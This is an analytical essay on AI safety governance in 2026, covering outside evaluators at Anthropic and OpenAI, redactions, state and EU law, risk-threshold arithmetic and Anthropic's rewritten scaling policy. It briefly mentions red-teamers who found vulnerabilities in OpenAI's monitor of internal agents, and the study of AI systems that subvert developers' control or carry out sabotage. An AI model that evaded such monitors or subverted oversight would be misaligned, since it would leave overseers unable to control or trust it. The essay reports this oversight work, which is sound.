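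Anthropic said the redactions were aimed at information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious concern, because publishing a more efficient training method could spread the acceleration that people worry about. But it is also convenient for Anthropic, since the same redactions protect its lead over competitors. METR can judge whether safety or commercial advantage better explains a particular redaction, but the public mostly cannot.

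A company can also limit an assessment before there is anything to redact. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving its models' abilities and making them safe. It did so midway through, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR disclosed this, so outsiders at least know that nobody has answered the question.

Before the METR team started work under the new arrangement, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR could not be a meaningful check on the company. METR's staff have friends at AI companies and share an office building with some of their employees. Gyges doubts that an accountant with such ties to a company could legally audit it. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

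The November assessment partly answers the first objection. METR took no payment for it, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. METR also published unwelcome findings, including that Anthropic had plausibly crossed a threshold it said it had not crossed. The second objection still applies, since METR noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

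Accountants check a company's books against settled rules, but nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Making reviewers more independent would not solve this problem, which Cotra (2026) raises in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra therefore considers talk of "auditing" premature and wants companies to publish the evidence, so that researchers can argue about it and develop standards. If Cotra is right, redactions do more damage here than in a financial audit, because they withhold material that others need to work out how to do the audit.

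Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the report, but thinks Congress should subpoena Anthropic to see the full version. This would resemble letting a parliamentary committee with security clearance read weapons reviews. Legislators could then check METR's judgment without revealing the evidence to competitors, though they would need technical staff to understand it.

### OpenAI's four assessors

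OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September 2026. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced pilots with four organisations on November 16. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Apollo Research will look for signs that models try to subvert their developers' control. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, will examine whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and manipulation. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

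The terms are narrower than Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access "is not comparable to" an employee's. Its staff, whom OpenAI must approve, will have six weeks with a handful of models, starting in early December. OpenAI will decide whether to grant any requests for more access. At least one of the models is for internal use only, and Transluce may not publish results about such models. This is a serious restriction if, as Apollo argues, some of the worst risks arise before a model is released.

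Some of the terms of OpenAI's pilot with Transluce protect the evaluators. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings, including those about internal models, and Transluce can take disputes to it. OpenAI is not paying Transluce for the pilot. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month assessment by a team of six. It treats the right to explain the assessment's limitations publicly as an essential part of the agreement.

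Apollo's team may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If another employee approaches them, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Under a further condition quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but it may not ask for them just because a finding is unfavourable.

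Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Von Arx said that conversations with employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that such assessments have no standards yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but sees the programme as a retreat from Altman's promise, unless it leads to broader access later.

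Outside researchers with restricted access can still find flaws. Earlier in 2026, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks trying to defeat the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected the system in use, but METR has not verified this.

### Who can refuse inside a company

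None of these evaluators can stop a release. Within the companies, that power belongs to executives and boards. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy implied that the company would pause development and deployment if it could not keep the risk acceptable, but version 3.0 dropped that commitment in February 2026. According to GovAI, Anthropic can now state in a published Risk Report that the risk across the industry is unacceptably high and still go ahead.

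Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, less careful companies would take the lead. It also argued that the old commitment gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could mean very costly safeguards or a pause. GovAI finds much of this persuasive and notes that the commitment always had an escape clause for when competitors did not match it. But it expects the change to make Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have warned governments much more clearly than a paragraph in a long report.

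Anthropic's policy requires its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve the Risk Report only if the decision to proceed relies partly on marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what already exists. The Trust is a body that Anthropic set up to help choose its directors and hold it to its public mission. The board or the Trust could refuse approval, but both are part of the company's own structure.

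### What the law adds

Five texts now deal with what developers must do before or after a release. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026), as does Illinois's SB 315. Companies can voluntarily follow the European Union's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. The White House accord of September 2026 is a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), lists six companies that have agreed to carry them out: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX.

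| Text | What developers must test | What they publish | Power to block a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Catastrophic risk, by methods that large developers set out in their own frameworks | The framework, and a report with each new model that summarises the risk assessment and any outside evaluators' part in it | None; the attorney general can seek fines |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much as in California | The framework; serious incidents go to the state within 72 hours | None; fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
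| Illinois, SB 315 | Much as in California, with annual independent audits from 2028 | The framework | None among its main requirements |
| EU Code of Practice | At least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Summaries where necessary; the full report goes to the EU's AI Office | The company must not proceed if it finds the risk unacceptable; under the AI Act, the European Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled |
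| White House accord | Not yet specified; companies are to form safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026 | No publication duty announced | None |

The three state laws mostly turn a company's promises into legal duties. Under California's SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework and follow it. The developer still writes the framework and may change it if it publishes the new version with its reasons. It may also redact trade secrets and information that could endanger the public, but it must describe and justify what it removes and keep the full text for five years, so an investigator can ask for it later.

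Legislators in California and New York have both voted to prohibit developers from releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but neither state now has such a prohibition. California's governor vetoed that state's bill, SB 1047, in 2024. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act with a similar prohibition in June 2025, but the governor then negotiated amendments that removed it and brought the act close to California's existing law. Illinois has done more to require checks on developers than to block releases. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers.

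Only the European Union can order a model off the market. The Commission's powers to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models took effect in August 2026, and it can fine a company that disobeys. But a company does not need the Commission's approval before release. The AI Office receives a report on the model and may act if it has concerns, so officials have to notice a danger and move quickly. A recall would also do little about copies of the weights that people have already downloaded. Companies may refuse to sign the Code of Practice, as Meta did in 2025, but they must then show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

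The American accord is too new to judge. Anthropic and OpenAI both describe their embedded evaluators as part of complying with it. Minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, and until then it is hard to tell what an auditor hired under the accord would check. The accord does not compel a company to act on an auditor's bad report.

### Two proposals for a power to block

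In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed that the law require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the leading companies. Under his proposal, the government could block risky training as well as risky releases. Companies would also wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

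*AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", a term for an industry shaping regulation to suit itself. The suspicion is understandable when a leading company proposes rules that smaller rivals might find harder to afford. But the plan would also let the government stop Anthropic's own training, which is an odd thing to seek if the company only wants an advantage. Whether Sacks is right probably depends on details such as which companies the law would cover and who would write the standards.

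Gyges's criticism of the September pledge applies only partly to this plan. A company can ask evaluators it has invited to leave, but a law could guarantee their access and require the company to answer them. Gyges also questions METR's social ties to the industry and whether it has enough staff, and a law would not by itself change either.

An earlier, more cautious bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Politico published the confidential text in October 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates considered the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Outside evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the bill would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic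 said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

A court hearing would protect companies from officials who wanted to punish a business they disliked or favour its competitor, and it would force the government to state its evidence. But that evidence would have to show that a catastrophe was imminent. Suppose a model might help a novice make a biological weapon, and its tests are as ambiguous as the ones that led Anthropic to add safeguards as a precaution in 2025. The government could show that nobody had ruled out the danger, but it could hardly show that the danger was imminent, since an attacker might need months of laboratory work after the release. By the time the risk was imminent in the ordinary sense, it would be too late to block the release.

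The bill would also have put the burden of proof on officials, even though the company has the model, the test results and the staff who understand both. Anthropic's 2025 policy put the burden on the company. A law could still leave the decision to a court but require the company to prove its case, for example by letting officials briefly delay a release while the company argues before a judge.

### Open about tests, weak on refusal

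AI developers are much more open about their tests than most governments are about weapons reviews. Anyone can read a system card and dispute its reasoning. METR has also read developers' internal documents, and no comparable outsider is known to have had such access to a weapons review. When a company redacts an evaluator's report, the evaluator can usually disclose that it was redacted. Defence ministries have better reasons for secrecy than AI developers do, but not for withholding even the number of reviews they conduct.

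This openness still depends heavily on the companies, which can stop inviting evaluators and, except where a law requires publication, can publish less. New Zealand's weapons reviewers publish much less than Anthropic does, but they can keep a weapon out of service. Even where weapons reviewers can only advise, a country breaks international law if it fields a weapon they correctly found unlawful. An American developer that releases a model against an evaluator's advice may not break any law, provided it has followed its own framework and reported what US states require.

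## How much risk is acceptable and who sets the limit

Suppose a test gave the exact probability that releasing a model would lead to a catastrophe. If that probability were 0.5%, the developer would still have to decide whether it was low enough. That depends on how much good the model would do and how bad the catastrophe would be, and no test of the model determines how people should weigh one against the other.

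### A limit derived from benefit and loss

The simplest method is to compare expected gains with expected losses. Let *p* be the probability that a release turns out to be dangerous, *B* the benefit of a safe release and *L* the loss from a dangerous one. Holding the model back counts as zero. The expected value of release is then

(1 − *p*) × *B* − *p* × *L*

This is above zero when *B* is greater than *p* × (*B* + *L*), so release pays in expectation only if

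*p* < *B* / (*B* + *L*)

If the loss would be 99 times the benefit, *B* is 1, *L* is 99 and the limit is 1%. If the loss would be 999 times the benefit, the limit is 0.1%. With a measured probability of 0.5%, someone who believes the ratio is 99 would release the model, and someone who believes it is 999 would not. Running the test again would not resolve their disagreement, because they could agree completely about the test and still disagree about the ratio.

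When the loss is much larger than the benefit, doubling the estimated benefit nearly doubles the acceptable risk. A company that becomes twice as optimistic about what its model will do for medicine can therefore allow itself almost twice as much risk, with no change in its test results.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule adds up gains and losses regardless of whose they are. Suppose a catastrophe would cost society 999 times the benefit of a release, but the company would go bankrupt after paying a tenth of that cost. If the company keeps the whole benefit and counts only the loss it would pay for, it would accept a risk of up to about 1%, ten times the limit for society as a whole.

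Even an honestly calculated total of benefits and harms can hide an unfair distribution, for example if subscribers gain and people who have never used the model die. Koessler and colleagues point out that people who set risk limits rely mainly on the ethical principle of utility, meaning total welfare, and rarely say so. Consent is another possible criterion. A mountaineer accepts a risk that nobody may impose on a passer-by, however large the benefit to others. A developer cannot ask for consent from everyone a pandemic might reach, so the nearest substitute is a decision by a legislature, which still leaves out people in other countries.

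Irreversible harm is also a problem for the rule. Expected values are a good guide when someone takes many small gambles and can make up a loss later. If a company makes 50 releases, each with a 1% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 40%. The gains from the other releases do little to make up for a catastrophe that society can't recover from.

The rule also treats the probability of harm as fixed. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk depends on how developers build and safeguard their models, rather than on a roll of "grim cosmic dice". Suppose *B* is 1, *L* is 99 and the probability of harm from releasing today is 0.8%. The release passes the 1% limit and has an expected value of 0.2. If three months of work would cut the probability to 0.2% but reduce the benefit by a tenth, the expected value of waiting would be about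 0.7. A developer who checks only whether the model passes would release it today and forgo the additional 0.5.

### The debate about values in science

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher of science Richard Rudner argued that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner concluded that making value judgments is part of a scientist's work.

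Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists can report how probable a hypothesis is without accepting or rejecting it, and let other people decide what to do. One of his examples was a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. A doctor who will give it to children needs more certainty than a vet who will give it to animals, so there is no single level of evidence at which the scientist should declare the batch safe. On this view, an AI tester would report the 0.5% and a board or a government would choose the limit.

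Rudner had anticipated this reply and answered that a scientist who settles on a probability has already accepted a hypothesis, namely that the probability is 0.5% and not 2%. Heather Douglas gave a concrete example in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), using studies of whether dioxins cause cancer in rats. Pathologists who looked at the same slides of rat liver disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Counting doubtful slides as cancer makes needless regulation more likely, while counting them as healthy makes it more likely that people will be exposed to a poison. The pathologist's choice affects the probability that the scientist later reports.

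Capability testers also have to classify doubtful cases. When a model writes laboratory instructions that are nearly right, for example, a tester has to decide whether a novice could have noticed the mistake. Jeffrey's division of labour still works for the last step, since a tester has no special authority to say how many deaths a medical advance is worth. For the earlier steps, testers could score doubtful cases both ways and publish both results. If both results are below the limit, the tester's caution made no difference. If only one is, whoever makes the decision should know that it depends on the doubtful cases.

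### Limits on risk in other industries

Koessler and colleagues give several examples of risk thresholds already used in other industries. In US aviation, failures that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. Under a common rule, operators must keep reducing risks that fall between two such limits until the cost of going further would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit.

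Regulators have mostly set risk limits by copying other industries or countries. Some have looked at the risks people already accept, such as driving, and a few have systematically compared costs with benefits. Many use a limit of 1 in a million a year for the death of one person. But for accidents that kill 1,000 people, the limit ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year, depending on the industry and country. Differences in benefit are unlikely to explain all of that range, so an AI regulator who copied an existing limit could justify almost any number by choosing which industry to copy.

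To compare harms with benefits, shipping regulators worked out how much benefit aviation produces for each death it risks, using company revenues as the measure of benefit, and applied that ratio to ships. Koessler and colleagues doubt this would work for AI, because revenue may not reflect benefits such as fundamental scientific advances.

They still favour risk thresholds for AI, partly for the reasons that apply to any criterion set in advance. A risk threshold also limits the harm itself, so it does not hold back a model because of an ability that turns out to be harmless. It leaves companies free to find cheaper or better safeguards, and it still applies when a particular safeguard becomes outdated.

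### Objections to risk thresholds

The main objection is that nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. There have been few incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is divided. Companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence about possible attackers and vulnerable targets. If honest estimates for one model range from 0.05% to 5%, the company cannot tell whether the model meets a limit of 1%. Koessler and colleagues accept this objection, so for now they want risk thresholds used mainly to help set capability thresholds.

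Another objection is that a general-purpose model, like electricity, has countless effects that its maker cannot foresee or prevent. Koessler and colleagues answer that regulators can specify which effects count. Regulators might include harm by malicious users, for example, but exclude harm to workers who lose their jobs to AI. Such choices can matter as much as the numerical limit. If the limit covered only harm within twelve months of release, it would leave out harm from a biological weapon that took three years to build.

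A fixed limit also gives a company an incentive to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing the estimate among several assessors. For a biological attack, separate people could estimate how much a model helps with having the idea, acquiring the materials, growing the agent, preparing it for use and releasing it. No single assessor could then easily manipulate the final figure. But the method depends on the assessors being independent. If the estimate multiplies five probabilities together and each assessor understates one by a fifth, the final figure will be about two thirds too low.

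The last objection is that people will not agree on a limit, because they would have to agree on how much a human life is worth, how much future generations count and how cautious to be when they know little. Koessler and colleagues reply that companies already make these decisions implicitly whenever they release a model. This is a good reply, because a company that doesn't write down a limit still has one, and an unwritten limit is harder for others to question.

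A risk threshold need not decide by itself whether a system is deployed. Crossing it could oblige a company to run more tests, or to notify its board or a regulator, who might have the power to block deployment. Koessler and colleagues think it is most legitimate for regulators to set the limit. Regulators can also consult the public first, as the US nuclear regulator did when it set its safety goals.

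### "Acceptable" and "sufficiently minimized"

The European Union's Code of Practice and OpenAI's framework both make release depend on the level of risk, but neither gives a number. Under the Code, a company may go ahead only if the serious risks from its model "are determined to be acceptable". The company has to describe and justify its own criteria, define measurable tiers of risk and leave a safety margin for errors in its tests and safeguards. The AI Act similarly requires that the remaining risk from certain other products, including some hiring software and medical devices, be "judged to be acceptable".

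OpenAI's April 2025 framework, which the company was rewriting in August 2026, requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The company defines how severe that harm would be, which gives a rough size for *L* in the rule above, but it doesn't state *B* or the highest probability *p* it would accept.

The two wordings lead people to ask slightly different questions. A company that has to find a risk acceptable must consider the danger that remains, while one that has to minimise it sufficiently can easily concentrate on how much its safeguards have achieved. If safeguards cut the chance of a catastrophe from 20% to 2%, the reduction is impressive, but 2% may still be far too much. OpenAI's "sufficiently" allows the company to conclude that, but its internal advisory group is also supposed to make recommendations that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible"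 while still reducing the risk. If the group finds the safeguards inadequate, it can propose better ones or a more limited release. The framework does not list advising against any release among the group's options, although a model would have to stay inside the company if no safeguards were ever good enough.

In both texts the company makes the first judgment, but under the European one, officials receive the company's reasoning and can act against the model if they disagree.

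### The risk that one model adds

OpenAI's advisory group also considers the risk from other companies' models. If a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

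The reasoning behind such clauses relies on marginal risk. Koessler and colleagues think limits should usually refer to marginal risk when AI makes an existing danger worse. They would state this added risk in absolute terms, because the same percentage increase kills far more people when the danger is common, like heart attacks, than when it is rare, like shark attacks. But they find it unclear whether to measure the increase against a world without AI, the world with competitors' current models, or a world that also includes the company's own earlier models.

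Suppose, as an invented example, that the yearly chance of a major biological attack is 1.0% without AI, 1.5% with rivals' models, and 1.6% if one more company adds a new model. If the law limits the increase in risk to 0.5 percentage points, the new model exceeds the limit when the baseline is a world without AI (an increase of 0.6 points), but not when the baseline includes rivals' models (0.1 points).

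| Starting point | Chance before | Chance after release | Added risk | Result under a 0.5-point limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The world with rivals' models | 1.5% | 1.6% | 0.1 points | Pass |
| The world without AI | 1.0% | 1.6% | 0.6 points | Fail |

The model passes easily when judged by marginal risk. But if ten companies each release a model that adds 0.1 percentage points, each release becomes part of the starting point for the next. All ten models pass, yet together they raise the yearly chance from 1.5% to 2.5%, an increase of twice the limit. Minor's objection to reviewing autonomous weapons one at a time has the same structure.

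A limit on the total would prevent this but would be unfair in another way. The rivals have already used all 0.5 points, so the new company would have to stay out of the market even though its model contributes least to the problem. Regulators could instead divide the allowance in advance. With ten companies, each would get 0.05 points, and the new model would fail. Somebody would then have to decide how many companies to plan for and whether a large one deserves a larger share.

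Marginal risk can mislead even when companies estimate it correctly. Suppose two models are equally good at helping an attacker, who needs only one of them. Either model alone would raise the chance of an attack by 0.5 percentage points, and the two together raise it by the same amount. Each company can truthfully say that withdrawing its model would change nothing. The added risk disappears only if both companies withdraw their models, and neither has a reason to withdraw alone.

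Such arguments matter less to weapons reviewers, who assess whether their own state could use a weapon lawfully. A rival's stock of poison gas does not make a state's own gas lawful. The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, but many states joined it with a reservation closer to OpenAI's clause, which let them stop observing the ban towards an enemy that broke it. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 ended this exception for chemical weapons by banning their use under any circumstances and allowing no reservations. It also has inspectors, so a state that gives up its weapons has some assurance that others have done the same, whereas AI developers have no such assurance about each other.

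### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep risks "below acceptable levels". If the company couldn't put those measures in place, it would have to pause. The commitment concerned the risk from Anthropic's own models, regardless of what other companies did.

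Version 3.0, released on February 24, 2026, dropped that promise. In the accompanying announcement, Anthropic said it had hoped in 2023 that its own staff would treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model, and that other companies would copy the policy. It had also hoped that when a model reached an important threshold, the evidence would help persuade companies and governments to act too, and that governments would be helping by the time the safeguards became too difficult for one company.

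The first two hopes largely came true. The policy pushed Anthropic to build classifiers that detect and block dangerous requests and answers about chemical and biological weapons. Other companies soon adopted similar frameworks. But test results near the thresholds were too ambiguous to persuade others, and the US federal government prioritised competitiveness and growth. Some of the later safeguards also looked impossible for a company to implement alone. The research organisation RAND had concluded that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security agencies.

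Anthropic separated what it would do itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. It could have kept the old structure by defining those later safeguards loosely enough to meet them, but it decided that this would undermine the spirit of the policy. The table summarises both lists from the latest version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| What AI systems can do | What Anthropic plans to do regardless of others | What it recommends for the whole industry |
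|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep its current protections or better ones | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Apply those protections to more uses, and advise governments on detecting such threats | The same argument for well-funded attackers, probably with security against state hackers |
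| Plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Report on its systems' abilities and behaviour, its monitoring and the overall risk | A strong argument that the systems will not do so |
| Automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Pursue ambitious security research, log and monitor all critical AI development, and assess its models for dangerous behaviour | A strong argument covering misuse by the most powerful states, malicious insiders and the models' own goals |

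The middle column mostly lists work to be done, while the right-hand column describes how safe the result should be. Anthropic expects to meet the industry standard for known weapons and for sabotage, without guaranteeing it. For the other two, a company could do everything in the middle column and still leave a risk that it considers too high for the industry.

Anthropic's reason is that if a careful company paused alone, less careful ones would take the lead. It wrote that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

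The policy still contains two promises to delay. If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the threshold for automated research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all the competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise applies to a close race against a careless rival, which is the case people worry about most. In that case, Anthropic promises only that it "would strongly consider pausing".

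Under Anthropic's policy, if the company judges that the industry as a whole is imposing a high risk, and goes ahead partly because its own marginal risk is lower, it must explain this in a Risk Report. The report must compare its models and safeguards with competitors', set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Unlike OpenAI's 2025 framework, the policy does not require the company's safeguards to remain stronger than a careless competitor's.

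### Karnofsky's reasons

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had helped develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023. Explaining the change, he said that a voluntary pause by one company had never been a central aim, and that he regretted how strongly the original policy had seemed to promise one.

Karnofsky argues in part that a company works harder toward a goal it can reach. Making models resist attempts to get around their safeguards was difficult but achievable, and the goal led many departments to cooperate on something they might otherwise have neglected. But Karnofsky saw no way to protect models against a powerful state's hackers within about two years except by pausing, possibly for years, or by restricting the company's work so severely that the effect would be similar. Staff could not plan sensibly for a goal they did not expect to reach, and they had an incentive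 to conclude that a model was still below the threshold.

Karnofsky also doubted that a pause would serve as a warning. In the political climate of early 2026, it would probably have made Anthropic look alarmist, while rivals used the opportunity to recruit its staff and raise money. A pause might be right in other circumstances, but Karnofsky did not think anyone could reliably specify them in advance, so he preferred not to make a binding commitment to pause.

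The argument about planning is persuasive. A promise that a company will break when it becomes expensive to keep protects nobody, and until then it can distort the company's view of its own models. The argument about rivals is weaker as a general rule, because every company in the race can use it. If each continues because the others would, each can consider itself the careful one while the total risk rises, as it did with the ten models above. Anthropic may be right that the world is safer with it at the frontier, but it also profits if people believe this. A rule that released Anthropic from its promise only when someone outside the company agreed would deserve more trust.

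### GovAI's criticisms and partial approval

In GovAI's analysis, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund trace how conditional Anthropic's old promise to pause had been. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version was much broader, saying Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. This clause was in a footnote, and many readers believed the promise was binding. Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting that impression, and understand why some people now doubt its newer commitments.

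They see the main change as one of starting point. Anthropic used to begin with demanding safeguards that it could relax if competitors did not match them. It now begins with more modest safeguards and will add to them if competitors do better or if it has a clear lead. The two arrangements would have the same result if everybody knew exactly what competitors were doing. When nobody is sure, the change shifts the default from caution to going ahead.

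Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will cite the change to weaken their own promises without publishing anything like Anthropic's Risk Reports. They think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or board approval for every model above a certain level of ability. They note that Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear weapons and cyber operations from the policy without explanation. They argue that if competition is the real problem, Anthropic should have been pressing harder for regulation. Amodei's legislative proposals in November 2026 partly answered that last criticism.

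Their first reaction to the rewrite was "rather negative", but they grew more positive as they studied it. They considered two alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and either paused, falling behind its rivals, or used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it was not. They thought it seemed better for Anthropic to explain openly that it would not make the promise. Anthropic had also kept its existing safeguards, agreed to report on models that only its staff use, and promised a significant effort to match any better safeguard that a competitor adopted at a similar cost.

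In their view, whether the rewrite does more good than harm will depend on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies respond. That seems fair, though openness about a risk helps the people exposed to it less than a limit would. Someone who reads a Risk Report can object to the company's decision to proceed but has no more say in it than before.

### The policy after February

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since the rewrite. In April it stated explicitly that it can still pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, and it allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust to request outside reviews of its Risk Reports. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8 and was still the latest version on the company's policy page in mid-November.

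The July changes affect who can check Anthropic's judgment. The company had promised to share unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who have regular clearance. It now promises to share them with at least 200 employees and to give the rest a version with minimal redactions. It must disclose when it has redacted something from a public report. It also narrowed the threshold for automated research. The threshold does not apply if AI research tools merely offset a slowdown from other causes and overall progress stays level, even if progress would have been far slower without them.

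Anthropic's announcement on November 10 that it had met this threshold is the first real test of what the rewrite changed. At a similar threshold, the old policy would have called for protection against theft by state-level attackers, and for a pause if the company could not provide it. The new policy instead gives the company a list of projects to carry out. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it finished one in October, almost three months early. The goal was for its automated search for ways around its biological-weapons safeguards to do at least as well as outside participants in its reward programmes could, and Anthropic judged that the search had met it. Zinner reports that the company said it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied.

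METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low. If a later assessment came out higher, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, would decide whether the benefits justified going ahead. The board and the Trust would need to approve that decision only if the case for it relied heavily on marginal risk. Anthropic writes that its recommendations would probably work best if third parties governed all the leading developers and determined which safety arguments were adequate.

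## Whether reviews have taken the place of wider decisions

Four cases that reached a critical point in 2026 provide a rough test of whether reviews replace wider decisions: the international talks on autonomous weapons, the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, Anthropic's decision to withhold one of its models from general release, and two training pauses at OpenAI.

### The talks on autonomous weapons

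States held expert meetings on autonomous weapons under the CCW each year from 2014 to 2016, and then set up the group of governmental experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. From 2015, some states proposed better national reviews as a response to these weapons. Minor warned in 2016 that this would take effort away from negotiating new rules. A decade later there is still no treaty, as Minor feared, but reviews seem to be only a small part of the reason.

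The December 2025 draft from the CCW expert group (GGE on LAWS) included reviews as one measure among many. It prohibited the use of autonomous weapons if nobody could anticipate and limit their effects as humanitarian law requires. It recommended limits on where and for how long a weapon could operate and how many targets it could attack. It also recommended that a person assess the legal obligations, with "due regard for ethical considerations". It listed legal reviews separately, among the things that states "should" do "in addition to their legal obligations".

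That wording was odd, because more than 170 states already have a legal duty to conduct reviews. In March, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, asked the group to delete "in addition to their legal obligations" so that the whole list could become the basis for legal rules. The coalition wanted a treaty to include reviews, whereas Minor had wanted states to discuss reviews and a treaty separately.

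By late August the treaty's supporters had made large concessions. The ICRC pointed out that the July draft no longer restricted autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, but still considered the draft a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiations. In Human Rights Watch's September 1 statement, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Bonnie Docherty also urged states to adopt the draft and said that a ban on weapons that target people could wait for the negotiations.

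Two days later the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, presented a shorter draft. He had removed a paragraph under which states would have refrained from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. According to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he explained that some states would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and that he thought "should" might weaken duties states already had.

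The same states that resisted new rules also resisted firm wording on reviews. Under the new draft, states "must" conduct legal reviews in accordance with their obligations. According to the United Nations transcript of that afternoon's session, the United States proposed deleting "must" and said it "cannot accept" a provision on reviewing modified weapons. Russia called one of the review provisions redundant and asked to delete it. Turkey objected to wording from a treaty it had not joined. Peru and Brazil defended the paragraph, which Brazil called "absolutely central".

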